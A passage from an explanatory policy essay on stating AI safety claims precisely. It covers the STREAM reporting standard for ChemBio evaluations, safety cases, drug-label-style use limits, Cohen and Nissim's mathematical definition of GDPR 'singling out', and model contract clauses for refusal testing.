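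Their example answer describes a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, and that a higher score would be only minor evidence for it and would require further testing. A legislator or buyer can then copy an explicit "undecided" result.

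*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong.

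One of their cases shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's makers later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of the original report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, but the easier format may have hidden the difference.

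All three reports appeared before STREAM did, so the study by Reed and colleagues shows which gaps STREAM could fill, but not whether developers who use it write better reports. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a badly designed test. For this reason, McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe. A contract that accepted a high STREAM score as proof of safety would make the same mistake as the advertisement that replaced "refused" with "safe".

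Developers may leave sensitive details, such as dangerous laboratory steps, out of a report if they give those details to an independent party who vouches for them in the report. The same arrangement could also work for trade secrets in a contract.

### Safety cases

A reporting standard helps people understand one test, while a safety case uses many pieces of evidence to argue that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment" (quoted in Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

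Suppose a bank wants Larkspur to answer customers' questions. Its safety case might divide the overall conclusion into three claims:

- customers rarely disguise harmful requests;
- the system refuses nearly all undisguised ones;
- the bank can detect and limit the harm from any that get through.

The 984 refusals support only the claim about undisguised requests. To support the other claims, the bank would need customer logs and a test of its own monitoring. Writing out the argument makes it harder to treat one good result as proof of the whole conclusion.

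Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for advanced AI often leave out the features that made the method useful elsewhere. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Developers also tend to make their case when they are ready to release a model. Aircraft engineers argue that a plane is safe by pointing to design decisions they made throughout development to reduce the risk, as well as to test results.

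A safety case can also become "paper safety", a document that people write to confirm a decision they have already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case should collect evidence about risks from the start. They are probably right about the method, but Greenblatt's worry applies to what a hurried company would produce if a law required only "a safety case". Such a law would also need to assign someone independent to challenge the argument.

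### Claims tied to a use, as on a drug label

Drug labels tie a claim to a use. The 2022 US label for the diabetes drug dulaglutide limits the approved use to patients aged ten or over with type 2 diabetes. It also states that researchers had not studied the drug in people with a history of pancreatitis. The label therefore covers two of the seven steps, stating what nobody tested and which uses the evidence doesn't support, and the manufacturer can't simply remove these statements. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other purposes, but the manufacturer generally may not promote it for them.

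SB 53 faintly resembles this. Developers must publish a new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). But the developer writes the list, and no regulator checks whether the tests support each use. Full approval for every use of a general-purpose model would be impractical, because people use one model for thousands of tasks. A developer could still state which uses each safety result covers, so that a refusal test in English wouldn't appear to support a product for French schools.

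### How "singling out" got a mathematical definition

Privacy researchers have given a legal phrase a precise meaning. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Its preamble mentions "singling out" as one way to identify a person but doesn't define the phrase. In 2014, an EU advisory body concluded that k-anonymity removed the risk of singling out, while differential privacy might not.

In a k-anonymous table, details such as age and postcode are coarse enough that every record matches at least k − 1 others on those details. Differential privacy adds random noise to published results so that they depend very little on any one person's record.

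Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, began with isolation, which means finding a description that fits exactly one record in a dataset. A ban on isolation sounds like the obvious rule, but nobody could obey it. Take 365 random Americans and the description "born on 15 March". If birthdays are spread evenly, the chance that it fits exactly one of them is

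$$365\times\frac{1}{365}\times\left(\frac{364}{365}\right)^{364}\approx 37\%$$

An attacker can do this without seeing any data. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) points out that an organisation that published nothing would therefore fail such a rule.

Cohen and Nissim's solution was to compare an attacker's success with luck. If a description fits a share w of the population, its chance of isolating one of n random records is

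$$B(n,w)=n\,w\,(1-w)^{n-1}$$

A description that fits one American in a million has about a 0.04% chance of matching exactly one person in a dataset of 365 records. If an attacker who has seen the published data can isolate someone 10% of the time with descriptions that specific, the published data must have revealed information about the records. A method is secure against this attack, called predicate singling out, if no attacker can use its output to do significantly better than chance.

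With this definition, they could prove that differential privacy prevents the attack but k-anonymity does not. Suppose a table shows ten women with the same age range, area and rare combination of illnesses. An attacker adds "born between 1 January and 5 February", which fits about one person in ten. The chance that this picks out exactly one of the ten women is about 39%, even though the full description is so specific that it would almost never isolate anyone by luck.

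These results contradicted the 2014 advice on both techniques. A defender of the advice could reply that the advisory body's assessment helps define "singling out" in law. Cohen and Nissim answer that nobody had supported that assessment with a mathematical analysis, and that it would be a mistake to define privacy as whatever a particular technique provides.

They also claimed only that meeting their definition is necessary for anonymity, not that it is sufficient. The definition assumes randomly sampled records and an attacker with no outside knowledge, so a method that meets it may still fail in real life. Nobody can honestly claim that a method anonymises all data if it fails even under these easy conditions. Two releases that are each secure can also reveal a person when somebody combines them.

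The main achievement of this approach was to make a legal claim "mathematically falsifiable". In *Privacy*, Nissim (2021) calls such results "legal theorems". *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation* (Altman, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) presented the approach to lawyers.

The work's effect on the law is harder to show. The EDPB's 2026 draft renames the old test "No Record Isolation", according to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. Data that fails this test may still be anonymous if the isolated record doesn't let anyone single out a person. The draft also suggests comparing what someone could infer with and without a person's records, which is the idea behind differential privacy. This is close to Cohen and Nissim's thinking, but the similarity doesn't prove that they influenced the draft. The guidelines are not yet settled, since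 the board was taking comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

Standards bodies could use the same approach for "robust" in the AI Act. Without defining everything the word requires, they could start by listing failures that rule it out, such as an X-ray classifier finding no more tuberculosis cases on a listed scanner than random guessing would. They would also need to allow for chance variation in test results, because almost any classifier would fail a rule that required identical measured accuracy on every scanner.

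### What drafters have to do

People who write laws and contracts can preserve a claim's conditions with four entries: the version of the test, the model or system it applies to, who runs it, and when somebody will review it. A better acceptance clause for Larkspur might read:

> An assessor with no financial tie to either party will test Larkspur 3.2 with Gatepost 1.4, on default settings, using 1,000 random requests from version 2 of the Plain English Requests set. The System passes if it refuses at least 975. The parties will review the test and pass mark by 1 December 2027, and before either component changes. This clause applies until they agree on a replacement.

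A system with a true refusal rate of 98.4% would fail this test about 1% of the time. One with a true rate of 97% would still pass about 20% of the time, so a buyer who couldn't accept 97% would need a larger test.

A law that cites a fixed version of a test will become outdated, but citing "the latest version" would let whoever edits the test change the law. When US federal agencies incorporate an outside standard into a regulation, they must specify the edition, and later revisions don't apply automatically. Legislators could put the general duty in the statute and leave the test version to a regulation with a review date.

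Whether a law names the model or the system should depend on the law's purpose. A rule about how developers train AI should name the model, while a rule to protect customers should name the system and state who is responsible for each part. To define the assessor, drafters could copy the *Code of Practice* definition of "independent external". That definition excludes anyone with financial, operational or management dependence on the developer.

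### Do incentives matter more than wording?

A sceptic could object that companies distort claims for profit, so better wording won't help much. This objection has plenty of support. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years, and that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests.

Nobody seems to have measured how much distortion comes from incentives and how much from careless wording. The objection that precise wording can't overcome incentives looks strongest for advertising and lobbying, and weaker for a procurement officer or legislative assistant who wants to get a claim right but has ten minutes. Precise wording also makes dishonesty easier to prove. If a developer registers a threshold of 60% before a test, it can't quietly change it to 70% afterwards.

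A company lawyer might also object that a precise claim is easier to sue over than a slogan, so demanding precision will lead companies to publish less. That is a real risk. Pieces, for example, could avoid making disclosures by dropping its numbers. A precise claim is riskier for a company than publishing nothing, but it is safer than a broad claim, because "refused 984 of 1,000 plainly worded requests" promises much less than "can't be tricked".

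SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith. Legislators added the exemption by amendment, according to the California State Assembly. It wouldn't help a company that a customer sued for breach of contract or that Texas accused of deceptive advertising.

Legislators could model a broader protection on US securities law, which since 1995 has shielded some company forecasts that come with "meaningful cautionary statements". Courts have often refused to accept generic warnings as meaningful. A similar law could protect a developer that publishes a safety result with its conditions, keeps the records and promptly corrects the claim when it no longer holds. It should not protect a developer that already knew of a contrary result.
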